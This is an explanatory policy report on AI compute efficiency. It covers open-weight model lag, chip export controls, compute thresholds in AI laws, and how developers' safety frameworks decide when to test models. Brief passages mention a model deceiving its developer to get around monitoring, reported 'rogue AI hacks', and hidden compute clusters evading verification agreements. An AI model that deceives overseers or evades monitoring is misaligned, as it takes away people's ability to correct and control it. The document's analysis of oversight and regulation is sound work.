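The lag between frontier and open-weight models is a fair guide to how quickly capability spreads, since most leading open-weight developers have much less compute than the frontier companies. Epoch AI measures this lag with the ECI. For each day from January to late May 2026, it found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it scores higher in as few as 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. If the open model's score must be higher outright, the lag is six months. Epoch AI separately finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

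Two government bodies run their own tests of open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026 and followed with *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both models on hacking tasks for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page adds an October result for the newer GLM-5.3.

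| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models against the frontier, January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Chinese against US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4–7 months |
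| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with US models two months old. CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed a similar gap between tests in July. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and the stronger Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). But in a joint test of hacking ability, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the newest frontier models. Public benchmarks therefore probably understate the lag. Frontier companies also hold back some of their best models, which makes the lag look shorter still.

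The models that lag by months also used much less training compute. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the ECI in January 2026 after training on about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. GPT-5 had scored 150 less than six months earlier with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 11 times as much. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) used about an eighth of the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was nine months older, and outscored it. The compute estimates for the closed models are uncertain, and they may be too high if Kaplan's remark about Anthropic's models applies here.

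A saving of 11x in under six months would compound to more than 100x a year, well above nearly every estimate of algorithmic progress. It probably reflects several things, including distillation, differences in how efficiently each company had been training, and models tuned to do well on benchmarks.

The simple model predicts lags of about the right length. With a tenfold gap in compute, shared efficiency gains of 4x a year, and compute growing 5x a year on both sides, the smaller developer would be about nine months behind. If distillation cut the gap to threefold, the lag would be a little over four months. The inputs are too rough to confirm the model, but smaller developers could be 4 to 8 months behind the leaders without inventing faster than them.

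In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for individuals to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

### Whether efficiency weakens chip controls

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Amodei argued in January 2025 that efficiency gains make these restrictions matter more, even if Chinese companies can match last year's American models with a tenth of the compute. He reasoned that companies put their savings into better models, so an efficiency gain makes each chip more useful and benefits the country with more chips the most. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might supply tens of thousands of chips, but that $100 billion of chips would be hard to hide. He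 also did not think DeepSeek's success showed that the controls had failed, because the company reportedly had about 50,000 chips, many of them models that the rules did not ban or banned only after they were shipped.

Others put more weight on what restricted developers can do with the chips they have. Barnett concluded that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, whose existing hardware is probably sufficient for current research. The think tank CNAS forecast in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) that fully effective controls would make training about ten times more expensive by 2027 for developers stuck with older chips. It still expected those developers to reach once-frontier capabilities only two to three years late, provided that algorithmic improvements remained widely available. AsiaOne reports that distillation could also undercut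 the controls.

Much of this disagreement is about which effect matters more. Amodei's argument rests on the performance effect, by which more chips produce a better model when methods are equal. His critics rely on the access effect, by which any given capability can eventually be achieved with fewer or older chips. Export controls can keep China from reaching the frontier without preventing it from matching last year's capabilities.

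Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of the ECI since 2023 has been American, so efficiency gains have not let Chinese companies take the lead. Amodei also expected that several companies would be able to build good reasoning models for only a short time, but Chinese developers were still releasing competitive ones in autumn 2026. The average lag of open-weight models had grown from three months (before October 2025) to four (in early 2026).

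A lag of months is also much shorter than the two to three years CNAS forecast. The forecast assumed export controls with no leaks, so the shorter lag doesn't refute it. Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, so nobody has observed how they would do without newer hardware. Ho thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold China back. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, has said the gap may be widening. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to chips.

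### Why a lead does not remove the danger

Commercial success usually depends most on how a company's model compares with its rivals', but a cyberattack on a hospital can succeed if the attacker's model is good enough to break in. A better model elsewhere helps the hospital only if somebody has used it to strengthen the hospital's defences.

Suppose, in the worked example, that a model becomes capable of a serious attack at 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. The leader has that much at the start, and can test the model and restrict access to it. The smaller developer reaches that level 3.3 years later, and a group with only 10^22 FLOP reaches it after 6.6 years. The leader stays 100 times ahead of the smaller developer, but more and more developers could build the dangerous model. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call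 the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread the "critical period". They want leading companies to use this period to warn governments and build defences.

Open-weight releases make that period much shorter, because a group that downloads a model doesn't have to train one. AISI treats the lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability as the time defenders have to prepare before the same ability becomes available without safeguards. Anyone with a model's parameters can undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. Even with that training intact, GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit-writing tasks in one CAISI test. Running an open model can also be very cheap. AISI estimates that a long attack on one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek's model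 doesn't get as far.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, a model behind the frontier, had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mozilla publishes the code for these fixes before users receive the update. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed only one click from the victim. Being behind the frontier hardly mattered, since the defenders had already fixed the flaws and a better model would not have protected users who were still waiting for the update.

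Defence may be harder still in biology. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Protein models can also require far less compute than general-purpose language models. By their figures, DeepMind's original AlphaFold took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute.

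## What efficiency gains do to rules set in training compute

A compute threshold is a rule that applies once a model's training compute passes a set number of FLOP. Legislators in Europe and the United States have used such thresholds to single out the most capable models. But efficiency gains keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, so a developer can later build an equally capable model that stays below the threshold.

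### The thresholds in force

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Two American state laws set a threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same threshold.

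| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| SB 53, all developers of frontier models | 10^26 | Publish a short report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days |
| SB 53, developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, and report every three months on risks from internal use |
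| RAISE Act, developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes the difference in reporting deadlines, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups a newer Illinois law with those of California and New York.

A developer above the European threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that is as capable as those above it. SB 53 has no such exceptions, so a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP falls outside its definition however capable it is.

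President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first threshold of this kind. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Even the lower figure was a thousand times the training compute of the original AlphaFold. The law journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recounts that President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

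### How a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose that efficiency gains cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of g each year. A capability that needs C0 today will need

C(t) = C0 / g^t

after t years. It will need a tenth of C0 when g^t = 10, so the time for a capability to fall from 10^26 FLOP to 10^25 is

t = ln 10 / ln g

The rate is uncertain, and the table includes a slow one from small training runs.

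| Yearly gain g | Years for 10^26 to become 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57x | 5.1 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 3x | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 4x | 1.7 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

At 3x a year or more, efficiency gains cover the gap between the Californian and European thresholds in about two years or less. Cheaper chips widen access further. CNAS projected in 2024 that better hardware and algorithms together would cut the cost of training a model to a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly 4x a year.

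Some capable models are already below both the European and Californian thresholds. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, for example, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The slightly stronger GPT-5, at an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

Whether a legislature should raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. To catch every model with some dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall each year by a factor of g, the annual efficiency gain. To cover only the leading models, it may have to rise, because frontier developers have been increasing their training compute about 5x a year. If the threshold starts at 10^26 and g is 4, then after two years it would be about 6 × 10^24 for the first purpose and 2.5 × 10^27 for the second.

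SB 53 mostly serves the second aim. According to its opening findings, the law should keep up with the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. The findings also acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that California may then need another law.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, cites a clarification that this count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI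 research.

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute on the forum, points out in the same discussion that Anthropic's statement is consistent with the company's Mythos and Fable models having used more. Nesov guesses that the models below 10^26 include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly 5.0.

Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with less compute than the threshold isn't a frontier model, even if it was the most capable model when it was released. Anthropic doesn't have to publish the law's transparency report for the model or apply Anthropic's safety framework to it. If the model causes a serious incident, the law encourages a report but doesn't require one. A company that trained an equally dangerous model less efficiently, and so crossed the threshold, would have more duties.

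Anthropic can still be covered by SB 53, because a developer comes under the law as soon as it starts training a single model above 10^26 operations. The duties then apply to every such model, including ones it uses only internally. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic has had those duties all along. The disclosure also doesn't mean that the smaller models went untested. According to the law's findings, the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks before it passed.

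Other companies may also use more compute than Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said on the same day that the company can't see its rivals' training figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic has an obvious reason to say this, but the statement also supports tighter regulation of the company.

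SB 53 has already missed a serious case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. McCandlish says that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fell outside the rules because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone.

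A lower threshold might not have been enough. Most of SB 53's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as serious harm to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurt nobody and did modest damage would count only if it fit that exception, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

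### What counts as training compute

A threshold also depends on which operations the law requires developers to count. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to a joint article by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. Google is one of the companies these rules regulate. The article argues that total training compute has since become a worse guide to capability, partly because some operations now contribute far more than others.

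OpenAI's o1 is its main example. Reasoning training probably added less than 10% to the compute used to train GPT-4o, o1's probable base model. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics, though part of the gain came from longer thinking at run time. Using the same compute for more pretraining would have changed the scores very little. Under a law that adds pretraining and reasoning training together, o1's compute would be less than 10% higher than GPT-4o's.

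A model's training compute total may also leave out computation used to train and run other models that helped produce it. A distilled student's ability depends on the computation used to train the teacher, generate the teacher's outputs and train the student. Developers also use models to write synthetic training text, and they train reward models to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

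The rules differ in which compute they count. The AI Act counts compute used for activities meant to improve a model before deployment, explicitly including synthetic data generation. Biden's order left out synthetic data. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but it doesn't mention teachers, synthetic data or reward models.

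In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain a student model and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Generating text for the student with a larger model, which was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, takes another 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

| What the count includes | Total | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 8 × 10^24 | None |
| Also the synthetic text | 1.2 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
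| Also the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 | 10^25 and 10^26 |

The compute needed to generate the teacher's outputs varies widely. For Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on synthetic data, it was about a quarter of the pretraining compute. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, generating the 4 billion tokens of examples would have taken only about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming two operations per parameter per token. Training R1 itself took over 10,000 times as much. A rule that counts synthetic data but not the teacher's training therefore leaves out nearly all of the compute behind these smaller models.

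If a rule counts a teacher's full training compute toward each student, a single large teacher could push dozens of weak models over a threshold. The smallest of R1's students, for example, is a weak model, but its count would include all of R1's training compute. Developers who buy answers from another company's model also usually can't find out how much compute was used to train it.

The version of the RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, before later amendments, avoided this calculation. It classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

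Rules also differ in how they count the compute used to modify an existing model. SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, treated a fine-tuned model as a new one if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 instead adds the compute used to modify a model to the compute used to train it. A developer that starts with a model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and upgrades it twice, using 2 × 10^25 each time, passes 10^26 with the second upgrade.

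The laws also give every operation the same weight, so an 8-bit operation counts as much toward 10^26 as a slower 16-bit one. Nesov specifies the number format for each of his estimates, but SB 53 doesn't distinguish between formats.

Counts of training compute don't include capability gained after training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes a model far more capable without further training by giving it access to files, tools and databases.

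### Compute as a first filter

Despite these problems, a regulator can apply a compute threshold before a model exists. Developers plan their compute budgets in advance, so they know early whether a law will cover a model, and an auditor can check the records afterwards. Capability tests require a model to run on, and they can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that a threshold spares nearly all universities, individual researchers and small companies, because they can't afford to train above it. It recommends using the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer examination, and having a mechanism for updating it. Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing mainly in the models with the most compute, and likewise thinks a threshold can identify models that deserve scrutiny without predicting exactly what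 they can do.

The case for using a threshold as a filter is strongest when crossing it leads only to a notification and a few tests. Covering a harmless model then wastes some time and money, while missing a dangerous one could be disastrous. That favours a low threshold, combined with a chance for developers to show that their models are harmless, as the AI Act allows. A threshold that triggers heavy duties at once creates pressure to set it high.

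Anthropic's disclosure weakens one of the usual arguments for compute thresholds, that outsiders can verify who is above them. Nesov, for example, had guessed that training an early version of Claude Opus 4 took about as much compute as 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips could supply in a training run, and halved the guess after the announcement. Researchers and journalists can't reliably tell whether a company has left a model off its list, though an inspector with access to the company's records could do much better.

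### Changing the number, or regulating something else

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in SB 53, including the compute threshold, according to the department's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under SB 53, the department is to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. The legislature would still have to pass any changes, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

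Anthropic called a compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, which implies that at least some Claude models lie between the two figures. If efficiency improves 4x a year, a tenfold reduction offsets only 1.7 years of progress. A legislature could write a yearly reduction into the law, but it would have to choose a rate. After three years, a threshold cut sixfold each year would be eight times lower than one cut threefold.

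Epoch AI considers periodic updates sufficient only if the only change is more efficient pretraining. Such updates don't settle how to count a teacher model's compute or how much weight to give reasoning training. The article recommends research into better measures of compute, more thorough capability testing, and rules for companies or for particular uses of AI.

Regulating companies rather than individual models avoids much of the compute counting. Revenue is easy to audit, and a rule based on it could cover all of a company's models. SB 53 instead uses revenue to narrow its heavier duties, which apply only to developers with both a model trained on more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in annual revenue. If either condition were enough, the duties would also cover large companies with efficient models and new companies with huge training runs. They would still miss a small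 developer with an efficient and dangerous model.

The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (2026), on implementing SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that California go further and set baseline standards for all AI companies. The agency also recommended requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and giving the state the power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. SB 53 stays in force as written until the legislature changes it.

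Capability tests measure the danger more directly than compute or revenue does. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. But testing every model would be expensive, so regulators still need a way to choose which ones to test first. They could use a low compute threshold combined with a company-level rule, and heavier duties could then depend on the test results.

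Another option is to limit the total compute a company spends on improving AI, which would include the experiments that produce new multipliers. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of the work that such a limit should cover. The definition is meant to still apply when companies relabel their projects, and Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. They exclude other work so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research.

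Compute-based rules also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This is a weakness because a quarter of the improvements that Barnett studied took almost no compute to develop. A limit on research compute would still slow the search for improvements, but it would not prevent some discoveries that need little compute.

### Agreements that verify compute

Compute matters even more to proposals for international limits on AI, because a cluster of tens of thousands of chips needs buildings, electricity and cooling, which makes it easier for inspectors to find than an algorithm on a laptop. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have controlled compute within California by placing duties on the companies that supply it, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act regulate only developers.

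Plan A, a proposed international agreement, combines monitoring with openness. As backslashN summarises it, developers could safely publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them to train dangerous models. Publication also helps anyone with an unmonitored cluster, so participants would have to make enough progress under supervision before smaller hidden clusters could train such models too.

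After Anthropic's announcement, backslashN worried that this time had nearly or already run out. Another commenter concluded from the same news that frontier models take less compute and algorithmic advances are easier to make than people had thought. Both would help a hidden project, so a pause under Plan A couldn't last as long as Plan A assumed.

A rough calculation shows the scale involved. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs

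10^26 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 29,000 chips

A run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900 chips. Amodei thought in early 2025 that smugglers might supply tens of thousands, so it isn't clear that a government would be unable to assemble even the larger cluster, though hiding it would be much harder.

If a hidden cluster can perform H operations in a single run, and a dangerous model now requires D, the time before the cluster is sufficient is

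t = ln(D / H) / ln g

Overestimating D by a factor of ten therefore inflates the estimated maximum length of a pause by ln 10 / ln g years, which is 1.7 years when g is 4. The size of the hidden cluster doesn't affect this error.

Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's statement doesn't specify this. He assumes for the sake of argument that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic seems to have found compute multipliers in 2026, after it pretrained that model, and Nesov puts their combined effect at about 3x. Anyone using them would still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2. The next, larger generation may take around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

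This is a good answer to the claim that verification has already failed, but it offers only limited reassurance about Plan A. On these assumptions, a hidden project would need 29,000 chips today instead of 87,000. If published gains continued at 4x a year, a year from now it would need only about 7,200. Nesov's figure for Fable is also a guess, and he had just had to halve another of his figures.

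A hidden project might not benefit from the full rate, however, because some improvements save less in smaller runs. At the 1.57x a year that Patel and Han measured, the compute needed would take about five years to fall tenfold. But a project that downloaded an open-weight model or stole a closed one could skip most of the training, and an agreement that monitored only large training runs wouldn't detect it.

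## How company safety frameworks count efficiency gains when deciding what to test

Laws written in FLOP don't count efficiency gains, partly because outsiders can't measure them. A developer can measure its own gains, so it can write its internal rules in effective compute. Anthropic did this from 2023 until early 2026 in its safety framework, a public policy that sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards) and describes how the company checks whether its models have reached them. Growth in effective compute was one of two triggers for a full round of tests.

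### How the trigger works

Thorough tests take time. Automated benchmarks take a few days, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on members' practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Tests for particular skills that an attacker would otherwise lack, such as laboratory technique, take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results are worrying. The most realistic tests, in which novices attempt a simulated attack, some with the model's help and some without, take too many resources to repeat for every model.

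A developer therefore needs a cheap way to decide which models deserve the full treatment. It can compare each new model with the last one it fully tested:

K = growth in physical training compute × compute multiplier

K is the growth in effective compute, and the developer runs the full tests again once K reaches a set factor, such as 4.

Suppose a company trains a model with twice the compute of the last one it tested. Since then it has adopted four efficiency improvements of 1.2x each, which combine to 2.1x. K is 2 × 2.1, or 4.2, so the company has to run the full tests on the model. If the rule counted only FLOP, the increase would be 2x and the tests would not be required. If the four improvements overlapped and saved only 1.8x together, K would be 3.6 and the company could postpone the full tests.

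Each new model is compared with the last model tested, so small increases accumulate. If three successive models each have 1.6x the effective compute of the one before, K reaches 4.1 with the third, which triggers the tests.

The factor determines how often a company has to test. If physical compute grows 5x a year and efficiency 4x, effective compute grows 20x a year and quadruples in

ln 4 / ln 20 ≈ 0.46 years

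or about five and a half months. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, used a factor of 2, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used 6. At the same rate of progress, those factors would require tests about every three months and every seven months.

### Anthropic's rule from 2023 to 2026

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, required tests after every 4x jump in effective compute and at least every three months. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the 4x factor but lengthened the interval to six months. Version 2.1 (2025) sets out the rule in detail, and version 2.2, released two months later, left it unchanged.

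In a footnote, Anthropic defined an effective compute increase of K as a performance improvement in a pretrained model "equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K". It planned to track this during pretraining by measuring performance on a weighted mix of datasets in areas such as coding and science. It called the method an open research question and said it might replace the measure with a similar one.

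The calculation is sensitive to small differences in loss. On a scaling curve like the one that Karypis and colleagues fitted, four times the compute removes about 7.6% of the reducible loss. A model with 7% less reducible loss than the last one tested would have a K of 3.5, and a model with 8% less would have a K of 4.3, so only the second would get the full tests.

The weights can also determine whether the company has to test. Suppose code and science share this curve, and a new model's reducible loss is 9% lower on code and 6% lower on science. With equal weights, the average drop is 7.5% and K is 3.9, so the company doesn't have to test. If code gets 60% of the weight, the average drop is 7.8% and K is 4.1, so the company has to test.

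The definition covers only pretrained models, so Anthropic measured later improvements by elapsed time. Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements, such as better prompts and agent software, also triggered the full tests. Anthropic said it had no metric for estimating their effects more precisely. The rule applied to existing models as well as new ones, which makes sense because a model already on sale can become more dangerous when somebody builds better tools for it.

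Testing on a fixed schedule can miss a sudden improvement, such as OpenAI's o1. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, K was about 1 at the end of pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that the gain on science and mathematics tests was equivalent to about a 10x increase in pretraining compute. Under Anthropic's rule, the full tests for such a model could have waited up to six months unless the executive responsible for the policy ordered them sooner. The rule's main wording also mentioned better results on automated tests in risky domains, and o1's scores might have met that condition, but Anthropic then defined "better" as a 4x increase in effective compute.

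Once a model met either condition, Anthropic aimed to finish the full assessment within about a month. Its staff had to identify the most likely ways to cause a catastrophe with the model and test for the skills those would require. They had to test versions without safety training, since a refusal can hide an ability, and consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with extra tools and training. They also had to forecast whether further training would change the results before the next round of testing. If they couldn't show that the model was far enough below a capability threshold, the company would treat it as having crossed that threshold.

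If one model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause pretraining of any other model that reached the same effective compute. When a model was only just below a threshold, the responsible executive could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

### The 6x buffer

Because tests are required only after a 4x increase in effective compute, a successor with 3.9 times the effective compute of a tested model can go untested. To allow for this, the first version of the policy required tests to give a warning while a model was still 6x below the dangerous level of effective compute. A model that passed could then be scaled up by the full 4x before the next tests and still be 1.5x below that level.

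In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not confidently predict the buffer's size with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need numerical predictions in the future.

To set the warning level, testers have to convert a 6x difference in compute into a difference in test scores. On the capability scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built from many benchmarks, six times the compute adds about 0.30. Suppose a score of 50% on some test marks the dangerous level. If the test has a slope of 3 on that scale, the warning should come at a score of 29%. If the slope is 10, it should come at 5%, which is hard to distinguish from zero on a short test. Testers can estimate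 the slope only after models of several strengths have taken the test, so they can't yet estimate it for a newly written test of a rare skill.

Post-training makes the conversion even harder. Davidson and colleagues found that learning to use tools improved performance on some tasks as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold would. One such technique introduced between two rounds of tests could use up the whole 6x buffer.

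Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the buffer with a requirement to make informal forecasts. It also dropped a rule about using 1% of compute to draw out a model's best performance in tests, and asked testers to match the effort they would expect from a real adversary. In the changelog of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic still calls a precise buffer an aspiration but says the science of testing is not mature enough to choose its size with confidence.

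### The move from three months to six

Anthropic chose to test less often partly because the three-month interval had led its teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and better methods. The last round under the old rule finished three days late, and the company said the extra time had improved the results. Even so, some of the tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

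This was a reasonable trade, because an on-time test that underestimates a model can do more harm than a late one. But the new schedule was loose in other ways. Anthropic promised to check "routinely" whether a model had met either condition, but didn't say how often. If a new model met neither, the company could release it without further tests under the policy, relying on results from a weaker model. Requiring full tests of every final model would have delayed releases and encouraged staff to rush, but those drawbacks are easier to accept as models get closer to a dangerous level.

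When progress speeds up, more of it also happens within a fixed interval. At 20x a year, effective compute grows about 4.5x in six months, which is within the old buffer. If progress ran twice as fast, it would grow 20x in six months. The 4x trigger would still apply to whatever part of this growth came from pretraining, but only the fixed interval covered the rest.

### Risk reports

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2, has no testing trigger based on effective compute. Instead, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the company's publicly available models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, and it must include test results for every model covered.

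Anthropic must publish a separate analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks, either by acting against its developers in high-stakes work or by automating research. It then has 30 days to publish.

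| Version | In force from | What starts a full assessment | Allowance for progress between tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | 4x effective compute, or three months | 6x buffer |
| 2.0 to 2.2 | October 2024 | 4x effective compute, or six months of post-training improvements | Informal forecasts |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | A report every three to six months; release of a significantly more capable model; a finding of significantly greater risk from an internal model | No set factor |

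The newer rule handles post-training better because it applies to the finished model, so a release like o1 could require an analysis even if its pretraining had not changed. Small improvements still add up, because the comparison is with the models already analysed and not just with the latest release.

The new rule is weak in how it covers internal models between reports. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that a model could pose significantly greater risks, which requires someone to examine the model first. Under the old rule, a K of 4 triggered the tests even if nobody suspected a problem. "Significantly more capable" also has no numerical threshold, so two careful people could disagree about whether a model qualifies.

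An assessment also has different consequences now. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that versions up to 2.2 committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Under version 3.4, the company publicly explains whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and commits to delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors. It argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, predicted that moving away from "hard commitments" would upset some people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy.

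Effective compute does survive in one part of version 3.4, an example that explains what doubling the pace of AI progress would mean.

### How other developers choose what to test

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum describes common practice among its members without attributing each method to a company. Some members set a minimum number of FLOP and skip the full assessment for models below it, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. For models above the minimum, research and testing staff discuss which training runs might produce a large jump in ability. They consider whether the company plans to launch the model as its flagship, how much compute it needs, whether it can handle new kinds of input or output, and whether it includes significant compute multipliers.

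In this approach, a multiplier is a reason for closer review, and nobody has to calculate a total. Staff can discuss it before training starts, whereas K depends on measurements of a model that is at least partly trained. If they expect a large jump, they can recommend closer monitoring or remove some of the training data in advance. But people asked about "significant" improvements may leave out small ones. A running total would include four gains of 1.2x, which could each seem too minor to mention but together roughly double a company's effective compute.

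During training, some developers track what the Forum calls leading indicators, such as benchmark scores and the model's perplexity on scientific or technical text. Nobody can yet reliably predict real-world abilities from improvements in these numbers, so staff look for departures from the pattern of earlier models. A sharp jump in a risky area can lead to immediate tests and tighter security for the rest of the run. A few companies have begun to build dashboards to follow the indicators live, though the Forum does not consider this established practice.

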